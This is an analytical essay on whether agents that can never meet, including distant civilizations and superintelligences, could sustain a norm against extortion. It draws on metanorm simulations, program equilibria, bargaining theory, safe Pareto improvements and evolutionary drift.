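Punishing usually leaves the punisher worse off, and the benefit goes mostly to others. In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod built a simple simulation of this problem, which Galan and Izquierdo (2005) later reconstructed in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*. Each of 20 agents can break a norm, which gains it 3 units and makes every other agent lose 1. Before deciding, the agent knows how likely each of the others is to see the breach. Any agent that sees it can give up 2 units to make the offender lose 9. Agents differ in how boldly they break the norm and how readily they punish, and the more successful strategies spread. The norm almost always collapses, because agents who leave punishment to others do better, and breaking the norm becomes profitable once few agents punish.

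Axelrod proposed solving this with a metanorm, a norm about upholding another norm. Agents in his second model also punish anyone they catch ignoring a breach. The norm survived in all five of his 100-generation runs.

Galan and Izquierdo repeated the experiment 1,000 times, for up to a million generations, and found that the norm usually collapsed in the long run. Cautious agents break the norm only when others are unlikely to notice. Anyone who does notice a breach but doesn't punish it is then unlikely to be caught either, so agents lose more by punishing than by ignoring the breach. As they become less willing to punish breaches, they also become less willing to punish those who ignore them, and breaches return. Willingness to punish can also fall by chance during long periods without a breach.

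The results also depended heavily on Axelrod's payoffs. An agent could gain at most 3 units per round by breaking the norm, but it could lose more than 3,000 by ignoring other agents' breaches. When Galan and Izquierdo cut both the penalty for ignoring a breach and the punisher's loss from imposing it to a tenth, the norm quickly collapsed. They considered the smaller values more realistic, since people who grumble at a colleague for being late rarely grumble as much at those who let it pass. Surprisingly, raising the gain from a breach from 3 to 10 preserved the norm in almost every run, because more frequent breaches gave agents more opportunities to catch those who failed to punish.

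These simulations are only a rough guide to distant civilizations, which can't copy each other's successful strategies. Still, they cast doubt on metanorms as a solution, because metanorms fail when breaches are hard to see, and distant agents can't see breaches at all. Such agents would have to predict who would make threats and then who would fail to punish the threateners, and mistakes in the first prediction would carry over into the second.

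The problem disappears when a cooperator loses nothing by withholding. Suppose it spends 3 units on goods for a distant partner and expects 5 units' worth of goods in return. If it predicts that an extorter would give nothing back, it saves 3 units by withholding, so it doesn't need a metanorm to make it withhold.

But an extorter might trade fairly with agents that refuse threats and extort only those that give in. A cooperator that excludes this extorter loses the 2 units it would have gained from the trade. If thousands of others also supply the extorter, one cooperator's decision hardly changes what the extorter stands to lose, so each cooperator has a reason to keep trading. Exclusion is therefore more dependable against agents that cheat their trading partners than against those that treat their partners well and extort someone else.

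Galan and Izquierdo note that when agents can punish only by withdrawing cooperation, misunderstandings may follow. A civilization that makes nothing for an extorter may be enforcing a norm, or it may simply be selfish. If others mistake enforcement for selfishness, they might exclude the punisher and then seem selfish themselves.

### Harming what the violator values

A punisher could go further than withholding and damage something the violator cares about. Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2012, reposted in 2017) is an early account of superintelligences that use such threats to establish a norm without meeting.

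In the story, a newly built superintelligence called 9-tsiak concludes that an older and stronger one almost certainly exists somewhere and will eventually destroy it. 9-tsiak simulates the older one and demands a large region of space. If the older one refuses, 9-tsiak threatens to use superweapons and respond with "minimization of your projected values within one parsec of space".

The simulated Older Brother answers that when it first awoke, it couldn't know that it was the oldest either, so it too was preparing to surrender to someone stronger. It therefore proposes a pact under which the stronger always protects the weaker's values, as long as this isn't too inconvenient. The two might merge their values, or the stronger might leave the weaker in control of its own star system. Neither knows in advance which will be stronger, so both gain from the pact, and 9-tsiak accepts.

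Older Brother then asks 9-tsiak to spare any biological civilization that might one day create another superintelligence. 9-tsiak objects that beings who don't exist have no leverage. Older Brother replies that if it comes to exist, it will destroy every superintelligence that hasn't committed to sparing such civilizations. 9-tsiak points out that by then Older Brother's own creators will be safe and it will gain nothing by carrying out the threat.

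Older Brother answers by citing Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment in which a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if the driver foresees that the traveller will pay afterwards, when paying no longer benefits the traveller. A traveller who would pay gets rescued, and Older Brother likewise intends to act as if its later choices could determine whether it ever exists. 9-tsiak agrees to the second condition and also promises to hide its activities from developing civilizations. The pact is why humans have never seen any sign of aliens.

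Some readers doubted that anyone would carry out the punishment. One argued that a superintelligence considering the vow already exists, so it has no need to ensure that it gets created. The war could also be very dangerous, since a superintelligence that had conquered many young civilizations might well be stronger than its punisher. Even a victory would mainly benefit future superintelligences that would compete with the punisher for resources. Metanorms were meant to solve this same problem, and the story avoids it by assuming that Older Brother can bind itself.

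Punishment is also easier in the story than it would be between agents who can never meet. Its superintelligences negotiate without contact, but they share one universe, so they can eventually use force against a violator. In *The Hour I First Believed*, superintelligences control separate universes and have no direct power outside their own. Alexander imagines them joining a pact to pursue an average of all their values. The pact could reward or punish beings elsewhere by simulating copies of them after their deaths and treating the copies well or badly. This would influence only beings who expect it and regard the copies as themselves, which several of the essay's readers did not.

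### Telling deterrence from extortion

A promise to punish extortion is a promise to harm anyone who commits it. If carrying it out would leave the punisher worse off, the promise is a threat by Schelling's definition, and agents who refuse to give in to any threat would not be deterred by it. A norm against extortion that relies on such punishment must therefore distinguish deterrence from extortion.

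Suppose again that the paperclip-lovers resolve to mistreat animals unless another civilization makes paperclips. A third civilization has been making paperclips for them as part of a trade and also owns a large stock for its own use. It could vow to stop making paperclips for extorters, or to melt down its own stock, though that would leave it somewhat worse off. Three possible criteria give different results.

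| Criterion | Mistreating animals | Stopping production | Melting the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the agent do this even if it influenced nobody? | No | Yes, if it expects nothing in return | No |
| Does it leave the other side below its normal baseline? | Yes | No, if the supply was always conditional | Yes |
| Does the demand require the other side to hand something over? | Yes | No | No |

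Stopping production isn't extortion by any of the three criteria, provided that the third civilization expects nothing in return and never promised an unconditional supply. Melting the stock resembles extortion by the first two criteria but deterrence by the third, since the only demand is that the paperclip-lovers stop threatening others.

The third criterion comes closest to the ordinary distinction between a robber and a police officer, but it depends on who is entitled to what. An empire that collects tribute could claim that the tribute already belongs to it, and that its threats only stop its neighbours from keeping stolen goods. Asking what would happen if everyone adopted the same policy doesn't distinguish punishment from extortion. If everyone were known to punish extorters, there might be no extortion left to punish, but a rule that punished people for withholding tribute would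 also go unused if everyone paid.

The first criterion avoids the question of entitlement, but an agent could get around it by changing its own preferences. If the paperclip-lovers altered themselves to enjoy mistreating animals, they would want to do it anyway, and their threat would become a warning. *Project Lawful*, a work of fiction by Yudkowsky and the pseudonymous lintamande, includes a version of this problem. Its protagonist, Keltham, demands changes from the gods and is willing to destroy the world if things stay as they are. The god Nethys wants him to succeed but would not himself prefer destruction to the status quo. If Keltham succeeded only because of Nethys's help, the other gods would treat the demand as a threat from Nethys and refuse to negotiate. Under their rule, they consider who arranged for the agent making a demand to want what it wants. The same rule would apply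 to an agent that rewrote its own preferences, though distant agents would have to infer why it has them.

According to a reader of Critch's post, a late section of *Project Lawful* also argues that agents would probably coordinate acausally to avoid deliberately minimizing the values of anyone they cooperate with, and might actively prevent others from doing so. Minimizing an agent's values means bringing about whatever it considers worst, not just ignoring its interests. Most agents that care about distant events would have something to lose from this, so they might agree on this narrower ban more easily than on a general definition of extortion.

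Keltham also gives a reason why some agents would give up resources to enforce such a ban. He thinks that for most people the worst possible outcomes are worse than the best are good. He argues that agents who feel this way and care about others would negotiate to remove a god of torment from existence, even if the negotiations took resources and might fail. They would want this for its own sake, so they wouldn't need a metanorm. But this is a fictional character's argument about human-like preferences, which distant minds may not share.

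The ban would still cover many of the important threats between agents who can never meet, such as tormenting animals to influence a civilization that cares about them. It would also rule out 9-tsiak's planned response to a refusal. A civilization that followed the ban could stop making paperclips for an extorter but could not set out to create whatever the extorter most wanted to prevent.

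## Whether there is only one such norm

Separated agents could adopt different norms, such as a ban on minimizing other agents' values, a ban on all extortion, or a custom of paying tribute. Even if they all reasoned well and wanted to follow the same norm as the others, they could fail to coordinate if there were equally good reasons for several norms. Game theorists have shown that when agents' behaviour depends on each other's, a very wide range of outcomes can be stable, including many maintained by threats.

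### What conditional programs can stabilize

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, proved a result of this kind for players whose programs can read each other's code. A player's "threat point" is the most it can secure when all the others try to hold its payoff down. The payoffs possible in program equilibria are exactly those that some combination of strategies produces and that leave no player below its threat point. Economists call such results folk theorems because theorists widely knew the original, about games that the same players repeat many times, before anyone published it.

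In Tennenholtz's proof, all the players submit the same program, which specifies a chosen outcome and a punishment for each player. The program compares its text with the texts of the others. If they all match, it plays its part in the chosen outcome. If one player's text differs, the others carry out that player's punishment, which holds it to its threat point. Every player gets at least its threat point in the chosen outcome, so nobody gains by submitting a different program.

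In the threat game, where the threatener demands 4 of the target's 10 units, the target can always secure 4 by refusing, and the threatener can always secure 0 by doing nothing. Peace, where the target keeps 10 and the threatener gets 0, is therefore an equilibrium, but so is tribute, where the target keeps 6 and the threatener gets 4. In the tribute equilibrium, the threatener's program does the harm unless the target's program pays, and the target's program pays only this threatener program. Neither side gains by switching, because a target that refuses ends with 4 instead of 6, and a threatener that changes programs gets at most 0 instead of 4. Doing the harm would take a unit from the threatener, but that part of its program never runs because the target pays.

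Some equilibria are wasteful. Suppose the target always pays and the threatener still does the harm one time in four, so they average 4.5 and 3.75 respectively. Both would prefer to drop the harm. But if the target's program refuses to pay any threatener that drops the harm, and the threatener's program always harms a target that refuses to pay, neither can gain by changing only its own program.

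*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extended the result for two players to outcomes that need a shared lottery. In one of its games, each player either fights for a prize or relinquishes it. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both relinquish, neither gets anything. If each player decides by tossing their own weighted coin, and both use the same odds, they can average at most 3.125 each, because sometimes both fight and sometimes both relinquish.

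To do better, each player submits a proposed lottery and a random number between 0 and 1. If the proposals match, the players' commitment devices add the two numbers, drop any whole part and use the result as the draw, which neither player can bias alone. An even lottery gives each player 5 on average. But a lottery that gives one player an average of 8 and the other 2 is also an equilibrium, and so is the reverse. The player who averages 2 accepts because fighting would also yield 2. If the proposals differ at all, the players fight, so both get 2 even if one proposed 5 each and the other proposed 5.1 and 4.9.

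Kalai and colleagues recognize that having so many equilibria makes coordination difficult. They describe a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with a huge stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. The two would probably sign the same contract if they talked first, but would be unlikely to do so otherwise.

Better programs don't remove the problem. The simulation-based programs that Cooper and colleagues designed tolerate more differences in code than Tennenholtz's, but they are hardly more selective about outcomes. With shared randomness, they can sustain any achievable outcome that leaves everyone above their threat point. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* proves a folk theorem for agents with private information who can commit to revealing it conditionally. Duclaux and colleagues show that any equilibrium of the original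 game in which players don't randomize remains an equilibrium among programs that can read each other's code, because each player can submit a program that ignores the other.

Distant agents can't read each other's code, so these theorems don't apply to them directly. But any substitute for reading code that could sustain a norm of refusal could probably also sustain a norm of tribute.

Biologists and anthropologists have reached a similar conclusion about populations in which nobody reads code. *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson 1992) finds that punishment can sustain any behavior, whether or not it benefits the group. Suppose a custom requires everyone to burn 2 units a year, and anyone who doesn't loses 9 to punishment. Each member does better by burning the units, although all would be better off without the custom.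 Punishment could keep people paying tribute in the same way.

This has a limit, which Henrich and Boyd (2001) attribute to the same work. If punishers gain more privately than they lose by punishing, punishment may spread at first but can't become more than modestly common. Something else has to keep most members punishing, and distant agents probably have nothing that would, so punishment is a poor explanation of any norm among them, good or bad. Where punishment does work, however, a norm's stability is no evidence that the norm is good.

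### What each side is owed

An agent that refuses extortion needs a view of what each party is entitled to. In bargaining theory, this involves two separate issues, which are what each party gets if they make no deal (the disagreement point) and how they should divide whatever they gain by making one.

The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers should choose the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains over the disagreement point, which is what each would get without a deal. In the threat game, if the threatener would leave the target alone when there is no deal, the target keeps its 10 units, because no deal could benefit both. If the threatener would instead do the harm, the disagreement point is 4 for the target and −1 for the threatener. A deal would save the 7 units that the harm wastes, and Nash's solution splits them equally, so the target ends with 7.5 and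 the threatener with 2.5.

Two agents who both accept Nash's solution can therefore disagree about whether the target owes 2.5 units or nothing. A norm against extortion is partly a claim that the disagreement point shouldn't include harm an agent would do only for leverage. Agents who reject that claim could sincerely believe they bargain fairly.

Even agents who agree on the disagreement point can disagree about how to divide the gains from trade. Suppose A and B each get nothing unless they trade. If they trade, B can get 10 units as long as A gets no more than 5, and each further unit for A reduces B's maximum by 2. If A's payoff is x, the most B can get is y = 10 for x up to 5, and y = 20 − 2x for x between 5 and 10.

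Nash's solution gives A 5 and B 10, because the product of their gains is highest there, at 50. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different solution in 1975, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. Since A and B could each get at most 10, it gives them equal amounts, so x = 20 − 2x and each gets about 6.67.

To see why the solutions differ, suppose B could originally have had up to 20 units, with y = 20 − 2x throughout. Both solutions would then give A 5 and B 10. If B now loses every option above 10 units, Nash's solution stays the same, because nobody was going to choose the lost options. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, B should accept less, because the most B could get has halved. Both principles are reasonable, and neither is obviously self-serving.

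If A accepts the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B accepts Nash's, A insists on 6.67 and B insists on 10, and they can't both get what they insist on. A thinks B is demanding 3.33 units too many and promising to ruin the trade unless it gets them. B thinks the same of A, which wants 1.67 units more than B considers fair. Ruining the trade would also hurt whoever does it, so each sees the other's position as a threat by Schelling's definition. Both refuse to give in and get nothing, although each is following the norm against extortion as it understands it.

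If each held the opposite view, A would ask for only 5 and B for only 6.67, and they could easily satisfy both demands. Sincere disagreement leads to conflict only when each party's principles favour that party. That may be common, because agents tend to find principles that favour them convincing. Agreeing that "extortion is bad" is the focal answer would not help them avoid this conflict.

### Merging values instead of sharing norms

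In 2023 Wei Dai asked Critch why civilizations would rely on norms at all, when they could instead work out their ultimate values and merge them. Each civilization would express its values as a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome according to how good it is, and they would combine these functions into one. Civilizations that all pursued the merged function would have identical goals, so they would have nothing to bargain over and no reason to threaten each other.

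Critch answered that merging exposes a civilization to exploitation, so it has to settle some boundaries first. The parties must decide whether to add their utility functions, as in a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, multiply them, as in Nash's solution, or combine them some other way. They must also guard against a partner that has deliberately given itself exaggerated preferences. Critch therefore considers handling boundaries more fundamental than handling utilities.

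The outcome of the trade between A and B depends on how their utilities are combined. If they add their utilities with equal weights, the best outcome gives A 5 and B 10. That outcome stays best until A's weight is twice B's. Above that, the best outcome gives A 10 and B nothing. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a weighted sum of n utility functions has n − 1 free parameters. Two parties therefore have only one number to choose, but they would have as much reason to fight over it as over the units themselves.

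The scale of a utility function is also arbitrary. If A triples all its numbers, the simple sum gives A everything, although A's preferences haven't changed. Multiplication avoids this, because tripling one factor doesn't change which outcome has the highest product. But multiplication needs a zero point for each party, which is normally what that party would have without the merger, so the parties again dispute the disagreement point. Critch mentions a related observation by the researcher Scott Garrabrant, that adding utilities is more like having no boundary between the parties and multiplying them is more like having one.

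Critch notes that even if a very simple function could represent everyone, its supporters would still have to check that no group of civilizations could successfully unite against it.

This is a good reply to the idea that merging could replace norms, because the parties need a shared view of their entitlements before they can merge. But it doesn't show that they would all reach the same one. Merging would be especially hard for agents without contact because they would have to know each other's values in detail, whereas they could respect a boundary without knowing what the agent behind it wants.

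### What might single out one norm

Symmetry rules out some equilibria. The players in the fighting game are interchangeable, so neither has a special claim to the lottery that gives it 8 and the other 2. If they also want to avoid waste, only the even lottery remains. But the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both treat interchangeable players alike, so symmetry is no reason to choose one solution over the other when the players' opportunities differ, as A's and B's do.

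The roles in the threat game aren't interchangeable either. Agents could restore symmetry by choosing a norm as if they didn't know which role they would have. With an equal chance of being the target or the threatener, an agent averages 5 units under both peace and tribute, since a successful threat only moves units from the target to the threatener. Peace is better if making the threat takes effort worth half a unit, because the average under tribute then falls to 4.75. It is also better if losing 4 units hurts a target more than gaining 4 helps a threatener. An impartial agent therefore has a strong reason to prefer peace when threats often fail, and a weaker one when targets reliably pay.

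Simplicity favours norms about boundaries, since "Leave alone what others control" is shorter than any formula for dividing the gains from trade. But that norm doesn't tell A and B how to share gains they control only jointly. Simplicity also doesn't clearly favour one of the two bargaining solutions. Nash's can be written in one line of algebra, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can be found by drawing one straight line on a graph, so which seems simpler depends on how a civilization does its mathematics. Nor does simplicity rule out a norm of giving in to threats, because "Give whoever threatens you what they demand" is also simple.

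Economists have also found that trial and error can select an equilibrium without anyone intending it. In 1993 H. Peyton Young, and separately Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, published models of populations whose members usually choose what works best against the behaviour they have seen, but occasionally make mistakes. In simple games where two players try to match each other, these populations spend nearly all their time at the risk-dominant equilibrium once mistakes are rare enough. When the players have the same payoffs, the risk-dominant choice is the one that does better against someone equally likely to choose either option.

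For example, suppose two agents get 10 each if both are trusting and 7 each if both are cautious. If they differ, the trusting agent gets 0 and the cautious one gets 6. Everyone would prefer a trusting population, but caution is risk-dominant, because it averages 6.5 against a partner who chooses by tossing a coin, while trust averages only 5. Trust is the better choice only if at least about 64 per cent of the others are trusting. In a population of 100, it would take about 37 simultaneous mistakes to make a trusting population cautious and about 64 to make a cautious one trusting. If mistakes are rare and independent, 37 at once are far more likely than 64.

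For a game with two different roles, the usual test works out what each party would lose by departing from an equilibrium alone, multiplies the two losses, and favours the equilibrium with the larger product. Under tribute, a target that refuses loses 2 and a threatener that stops making threats loses 4, so the product is 8. Under peace, a threatener that starts making threats loses 1, but a target that becomes willing to pay loses nothing, because nobody is threatening it. The product is 0, so the test favours tribute. It would favour peace only if being known to refuse were worth more than 8 units to an unthreatened target. If distant agents did learn by trial and error, this result would weaken the case for the norm against extortion.

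These models don't seem to apply to agents who never interact. They require a population whose members see what others have done and respond to it, so that enough mistakes can eventually tip everyone to another equilibrium. Civilizations out of contact can't observe each other's behaviour, so one civilization's mistake can't affect what another learns. Neighbouring civilizations might go through the process separately in many regions, but each region's result would depend on local payoffs and would concern how to treat neighbours.

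An agent could still use risk dominance as a rule for a single decision, by treating each of the other party's options as equally likely. But the probabilities then depend on how the agent lists the options. A threatener that counts one way of refusing and one way of paying would expect half of all targets to refuse, and would make threats. If it counted five ways of refusing and one of paying, it would expect 83 per cent to refuse, and would not threaten them.

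Kalai and colleagues suggest selecting more deliberately, by limiting the available commitment devices so that they lead only to efficient outcomes, or only to fair ones. A legal system can do something like this by refusing to enforce certain contracts. No institution could do it for agents in separate regions, so each would have to limit its own options and hope that the others had the same idea of fairness. Symmetry, simplicity and a dislike of waste might well lead many of them to respect clear boundaries. They are much less likely to all divide the gains from trade in the same way, so it matters a great deal how much they lose when their standards clash.

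### Rejecting unfair offers some of the time

Yudkowsky's proposal for the ultimatum game reduces these losses by having the responder accept an unfair offer only some of the time. To deter an offer of $4 out of $10, the responder accepts it just under five times in six. It then averages about $3.33 when it gets that offer, 67 cents less than if it always accepted.

A and B could do the same. If A proposes 6.67 each, B can accept just under three quarters of the time, so that each averages about 5, which is what B thinks A deserves. If B proposes 5 for A and 10 for itself, A can accept just under two thirds of the time, so that B averages about 6.67 and A about 3.33. They lose about a quarter of the proposed trade's value in the first case and about a third in the second, instead of all of it.

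Neither party has to change its mind about what is fair. But agents without contact would have to use a general theory of each other's values to estimate how much the other values each outcome. They also couldn't make offers, so each would have to be disposed to accept some predictable share of demands. If B overestimated how often it could accept A's demands without rewarding A for making them, it would encourage demands instead of deterring them.

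### Safe Pareto improvements

A more ambitious idea is to leave everyone's demands unchanged and make conflict less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements in 2022. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems, describes later work on them.

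A safe Pareto improvement is a transformation f of the strategies p that all the agents would originally have used. For every p in some specified set, f(p) must be at least as good as p for every agent. The agents don't need to know which p they will end up with. They also don't need to agree on a fair division, so the method could help even if there is no single norm for them to discover.

One example is a surrogate goal. Suppose the target in the threat game comes to dislike some harmless event, such as the drawing of a purple triangle, as much as it dislikes losing 6 units. It is then as likely to pay to prevent the triangle as to prevent the original harm. If drawing the triangle makes the threatener lose 0.9 units instead of 1, the threatener will prefer to threaten to draw the triangle. If the target pays, the outcome is the same as before. If it refuses, the threatener draws the triangle,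 and the target keeps all 10 units by its original values.

A surrogate goal protects the target but doesn't make threats any rarer. The threatener loses slightly less when a threat fails, so the refusal threshold rises from 80 to almost 82 per cent. But failed threats do almost no damage. For a civilization that cares about distant animals, that could be an enormous improvement, provided that distant threateners could work out that it had a surrogate goal and what the goal was.

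Another kind of safe Pareto improvement is renegotiation. Each agent keeps its original demand but adds a fallback in case the demands clash. If the other agent also renegotiates, each proposes less destructive outcomes, and they accept one if their proposals match. The agenda also describes agents who agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one, and mentions single combat as a possible historical precedent.

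DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé showed in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, agents would each choose to renegotiate in a way that leaves nobody worse off than if they had fully conceded to the other's demand. In the dispute between A and B, A would have got 5 by conceding, and B would have got 6.67. Both can get these amounts at once, since B could get as much as 10 while A gets 5.

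| How A and B handle their dispute | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|
| Both refuse outright | 0 | 0 |
| A makes the offer and B sometimes rejects it | 5 | 5 |
| B makes the offer and A sometimes rejects it | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Both renegotiate after their demands clash | 5 | 6.67 |

Neither party gains by provoking a clash, because renegotiation gives it no more than conceding would have. This also helps with what the agenda calls the SPI selection problem, where agents might insist on different safe Pareto improvements and so recreate the original dispute. If each accepts any improvement that gives the other no more than conceding would, their lists of acceptable outcomes overlap.

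Renegotiation is riskier when one side is plainly an extorter. In the threat game, a target that pays is left with 6 units, and a threatener that drops its threat gets 0. They could reach the same payoffs after a refusal if the target destroyed 4 of its own units and the threatener did nothing. Both would be better off than if the threatener carried out its threat. But the threatener would then lose nothing when refused, so random threats would be profitable unless every target refused. In a population where 90 per cent refuse, threateners that had previously made no threats would start making them, and a refuser who used to keep all 10 units could end up with 6.

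The definition of a safe Pareto improvement doesn't rule this out, because it compares outcomes for the same original strategies, and here the threatener has changed its strategy in response to the improvement. The agenda therefore considers two further conditions. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands as it would have if the other hadn't taken part. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands as if it had known beforehand that the other wouldn't take part. A threatener that threatens everybody because it expects most targets to renegotiate treats participants and non-participants alike, so it can satisfy the first condition while violating the second. Researchers haven't settled which condition agents should insist on.

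Oesterheld has also pointed out that showing a change improves on a particular set of default strategies doesn't show that agents should choose it over strategies outside that set. In the threat game, a target might do better by refusing to pay than by adopting any improvement on its default of sometimes paying. Renegotiation is partly an attempt to address this problem, since it can start from any strategies.

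The 2024 result also relies on assumptions about what agents know and believe. It assumes that they commit independently of each other, which seems to suit agents who can't exchange signals, unless they choose their commitments by predicting one another's. It also assumes that each can verify how the other's commitment would have responded to different commitments. Otherwise, an agent can't tell whether the other has raised its demands to exploit the offer of a milder outcome. The Center on Long-Term Risk is investigating whether surrogate goals could avoid this requirement, because others might only need to verify that an agent's goals have changed, but distant agents can't verify that either.

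Agents must also expect that those who decline to renegotiate won't bargain harder against those who do. This expectation is reasonable if bargaining harder would disqualify an agent from the offer to renegotiate. But the agenda includes the caveat that agents might set their demands according to coarse information, such as whether the other side uses safe Pareto improvements at all. Civilizations without contact probably couldn't know anything more detailed about each other.

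## Whether the norm would survive agents who depart from it

Suppose 90 per cent of the agents in a large universe already refuse threats. This is above the 80 per cent refusal threshold in the threat game, so threateners who care about their own gains make no random threats. The norm is still vulnerable, because agents have no particular reason to remain refusers while nobody makes threats, and refusers do worse than agents who give in when a few threats do occur.

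### Drift while nobody makes threats

If nobody threatens them, an agent that would refuse and an agent that would pay each keep all 10 units. Neither policy has an advantage, so the share of refusers can change through chance and error, which is called drift. Suppose that in each period 1 per cent of agents forget their policy and choose a new one by tossing a coin. The share of refusers then falls from 90 per cent to below 80 per cent in 29 periods, and threats become profitable again.

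*Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) analyses drift in a small ultimatum game with the same structure. A proposer can make a high offer, which gives both players 2, or a low one. If the responder accepts the low offer, the proposer gets 3 and the responder gets 1. If the responder refuses it, both get nothing. Proposers do better on average with the high offer once more than a third of responders refuse low ones. In the model, more successful strategies spread, but a few players in each role choose at random.

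When nearly all proposers make high offers, responders lose very little by being willing to refuse low ones, and random choices push them towards an even split between refusing and accepting. High offers can then last indefinitely, because only a third of responders need to be willing to refuse low ones. But responders who accept a stray low offer do better than those who refuse it, so this works only if responders are more than about 5.8 times as prone to random choices as proposers. Gale and colleagues find such a difference plausible, because people pay less attention when little is at stake, and responders have little at stake when low offers are rare.

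Refusal is much harder to sustain in the threat game, because an even split between refusing and giving in is far below the 80 per cent refusal needed to stop threats. Gale and colleagues point out that if the proposer could get 5 instead of 3 from a low offer, refusal would collapse however noisy the responders were. Proposers would then stop making low offers only if 60 per cent of responders refused them. According to *Fairness in the multi-proposer-multi-responder ultimatum game*, people in Western industrialized societies reject offers of less than 20 per cent about half the time. That is enough to make such offers a poor choice, but it would not be enough to stop threats here.

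However, errors don't have to produce an even split. *A Model of Evolutionary Drift* finds that when players' errors depend on how many others in the same role share their strategy, the resulting drift can stabilize outcomes even if players would do equally well by switching. If refusal is the obvious default, a confused agent that copies what it thinks most others do would go back to refusing, so drift may do little harm. But the focal argument for refusing threats is weaker than the one for condemning them.

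### Free riding on other agents' refusals

Suppose each agent has a 1 per cent chance per period of facing a stray threat, perhaps from a threatener that misjudges the population. An agent that refuses loses 6 units and one that gives in loses 4, so their average losses per period are 0.06 and 0.04 units. Both benefit from the absence of other threats, but only the refusers deter those threats, so refusal is a public good and agents that give in are free riders.

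In a population of 100 with 81 refusers, a refuser might keep refusing for fear of bringing threats back. But in a very large universe, no single agent's policy affects the total. Paying is always better, though by only 0.02 units per period, and if agents respond to that difference, the share of refusers will eventually fall below 80 per cent.

The decline would then speed up. Once threateners threaten everyone, each refuser loses 2 units more than a payer in every period, and agents abandon refusal until nearly everyone pays. An agent that went back to refusing alone would make itself worse off. To restore the norm, more than 80 per cent of the population would have to start refusing again at the same time.

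### When threateners choose their targets

Free riding is possible because threateners can't tell which agents would give in. If they could predict this perfectly, they would threaten every agent who would give in and no one else, so refusing would fully protect the refuser but nobody else.

The table covers less accurate predictions. Each agent meets one threatener, which makes a threat only if it expects the agent to give in. The threatener predicts both groups equally well.

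| Accuracy of predictions | Payer's average loss | Refuser's average loss | Share of refusers above which threats stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 80% |
| 60% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 86% |
| 70% | 2.8 | 1.8 | 90% |
| 90% | 3.6 | 0.6 | 97% |

Anyone who hopes the norm will protect everybody faces a dilemma. If threateners cannot predict who will refuse, refusal by 80 per cent of agents protects the whole population, but each refuser would do better by giving in. If threateners can predict this very well, refusers benefit from their own policy, but agents who give in are not protected until hardly any of them are left.

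Between these extremes, the norm can recover from departures. At 70 per cent accuracy, threats stop once slightly more than 90 per cent of agents refuse. If drift or free riding then lowers the share below that level, threats resume and hurt payers more than refusers, so agents who follow their own interests return to refusing. The share would probably rise and fall around 90 per cent, with threats uncommon but never permanently gone. But at 55 per cent accuracy, payers would lose 2.2 units on average and refusers 2.7, so a decline in refusal would lead still more agents to stop refusing.

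Refusing becomes the better policy when threateners' accuracy in predicting their targets exceeds the harm divided by the sum of the harm and the demand. This threshold is 60 per cent in the threat game, but it would be almost 94 per cent if the harm were 60 with the same demand. Self-repair is therefore plausible for moderate threats, provided that distant threateners can predict their targets fairly well, and much less plausible for extreme ones.

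### Whether correlated choice removes the free riding

A free rider assumes that others will keep refusing to give in to threats even if it gives in. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about similar agents can't assume this, because its decision to give in suggests that they are giving in too.

Such an agent needs much weaker evidence to maintain an established norm than to start one. With stray threats at 1 per cent, it loses only 0.02 units more by refusing than by paying, whereas a return to general threats would make a payer lose nearly 4 units more than before. If refusing would convince the agent that the norm was safe, refusing is the better choice when paying would lead it to believe that the chance of collapse was more than about 0.5 per cent. With a harm of 60, this threshold is about 14 per cent.

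But an agent tempted to free ride may not think of itself as typical. Suppose 90 per cent of agents refuse out of habit, and another 5 per cent refuse but have noticed that paying is slightly better. If the agents in this smaller group treat their choices as evidence only about each other, they can all switch to paying and still leave a safe 90 per cent refusing. Others may notice later and reason the same way. Eventually some group's switch would take the share of refusers below 80 per cent, and that group has good reason to keep refusing. Without contact, its members could hardly know they belonged to it.

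Agents might do better if they could recognize others like themselves. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós et al., 2025) describes an agent that cooperates with those it infers are like itself, and cooperation emerged in the paper's evolutionary simulations. But the agent relies on theory of mind, interpreting others' behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires, and distant agents cannot observe each other's behaviour.

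### Ownership and fairness in evolving populations

Biologists have studied a comparable norm among animals that hold territories. In the Hawk–Dove game, two animals want the same resource. A hawk fights for it, while a dove gives way to a hawk and shares with another dove. John Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker explained respect for ownership in 1976 with what biologists call the *bourgeois* strategy, in which an animal plays hawk when it is the owner and dove when it is the intruder.

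For example, suppose the resource is worth 4 and the loser of a fight suffers an injury worth −10, so two evenly matched hawks average −3. If each animal owns the resource half the time, a bourgeois animal in a bourgeois population averages 2. An animal that always fought would average 0.5, and one that never fought would average 1, so neither alternative can spread. Willingness to defend property doesn't drift in this game, because an owner that won't fight has to share with every intruder.

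The reverse custom, in which owners give way to intruders, is equally stable in the model but rare in nature. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* (Berger and De Silva, 2021) notes that theorists can explain this rarity only by adding a difference between the two sides, such as owners valuing the property more. The game therefore shows how a norm of respecting ownership could last once it existed, but it gives distant agents no reason to expect that norm rather than its opposite.

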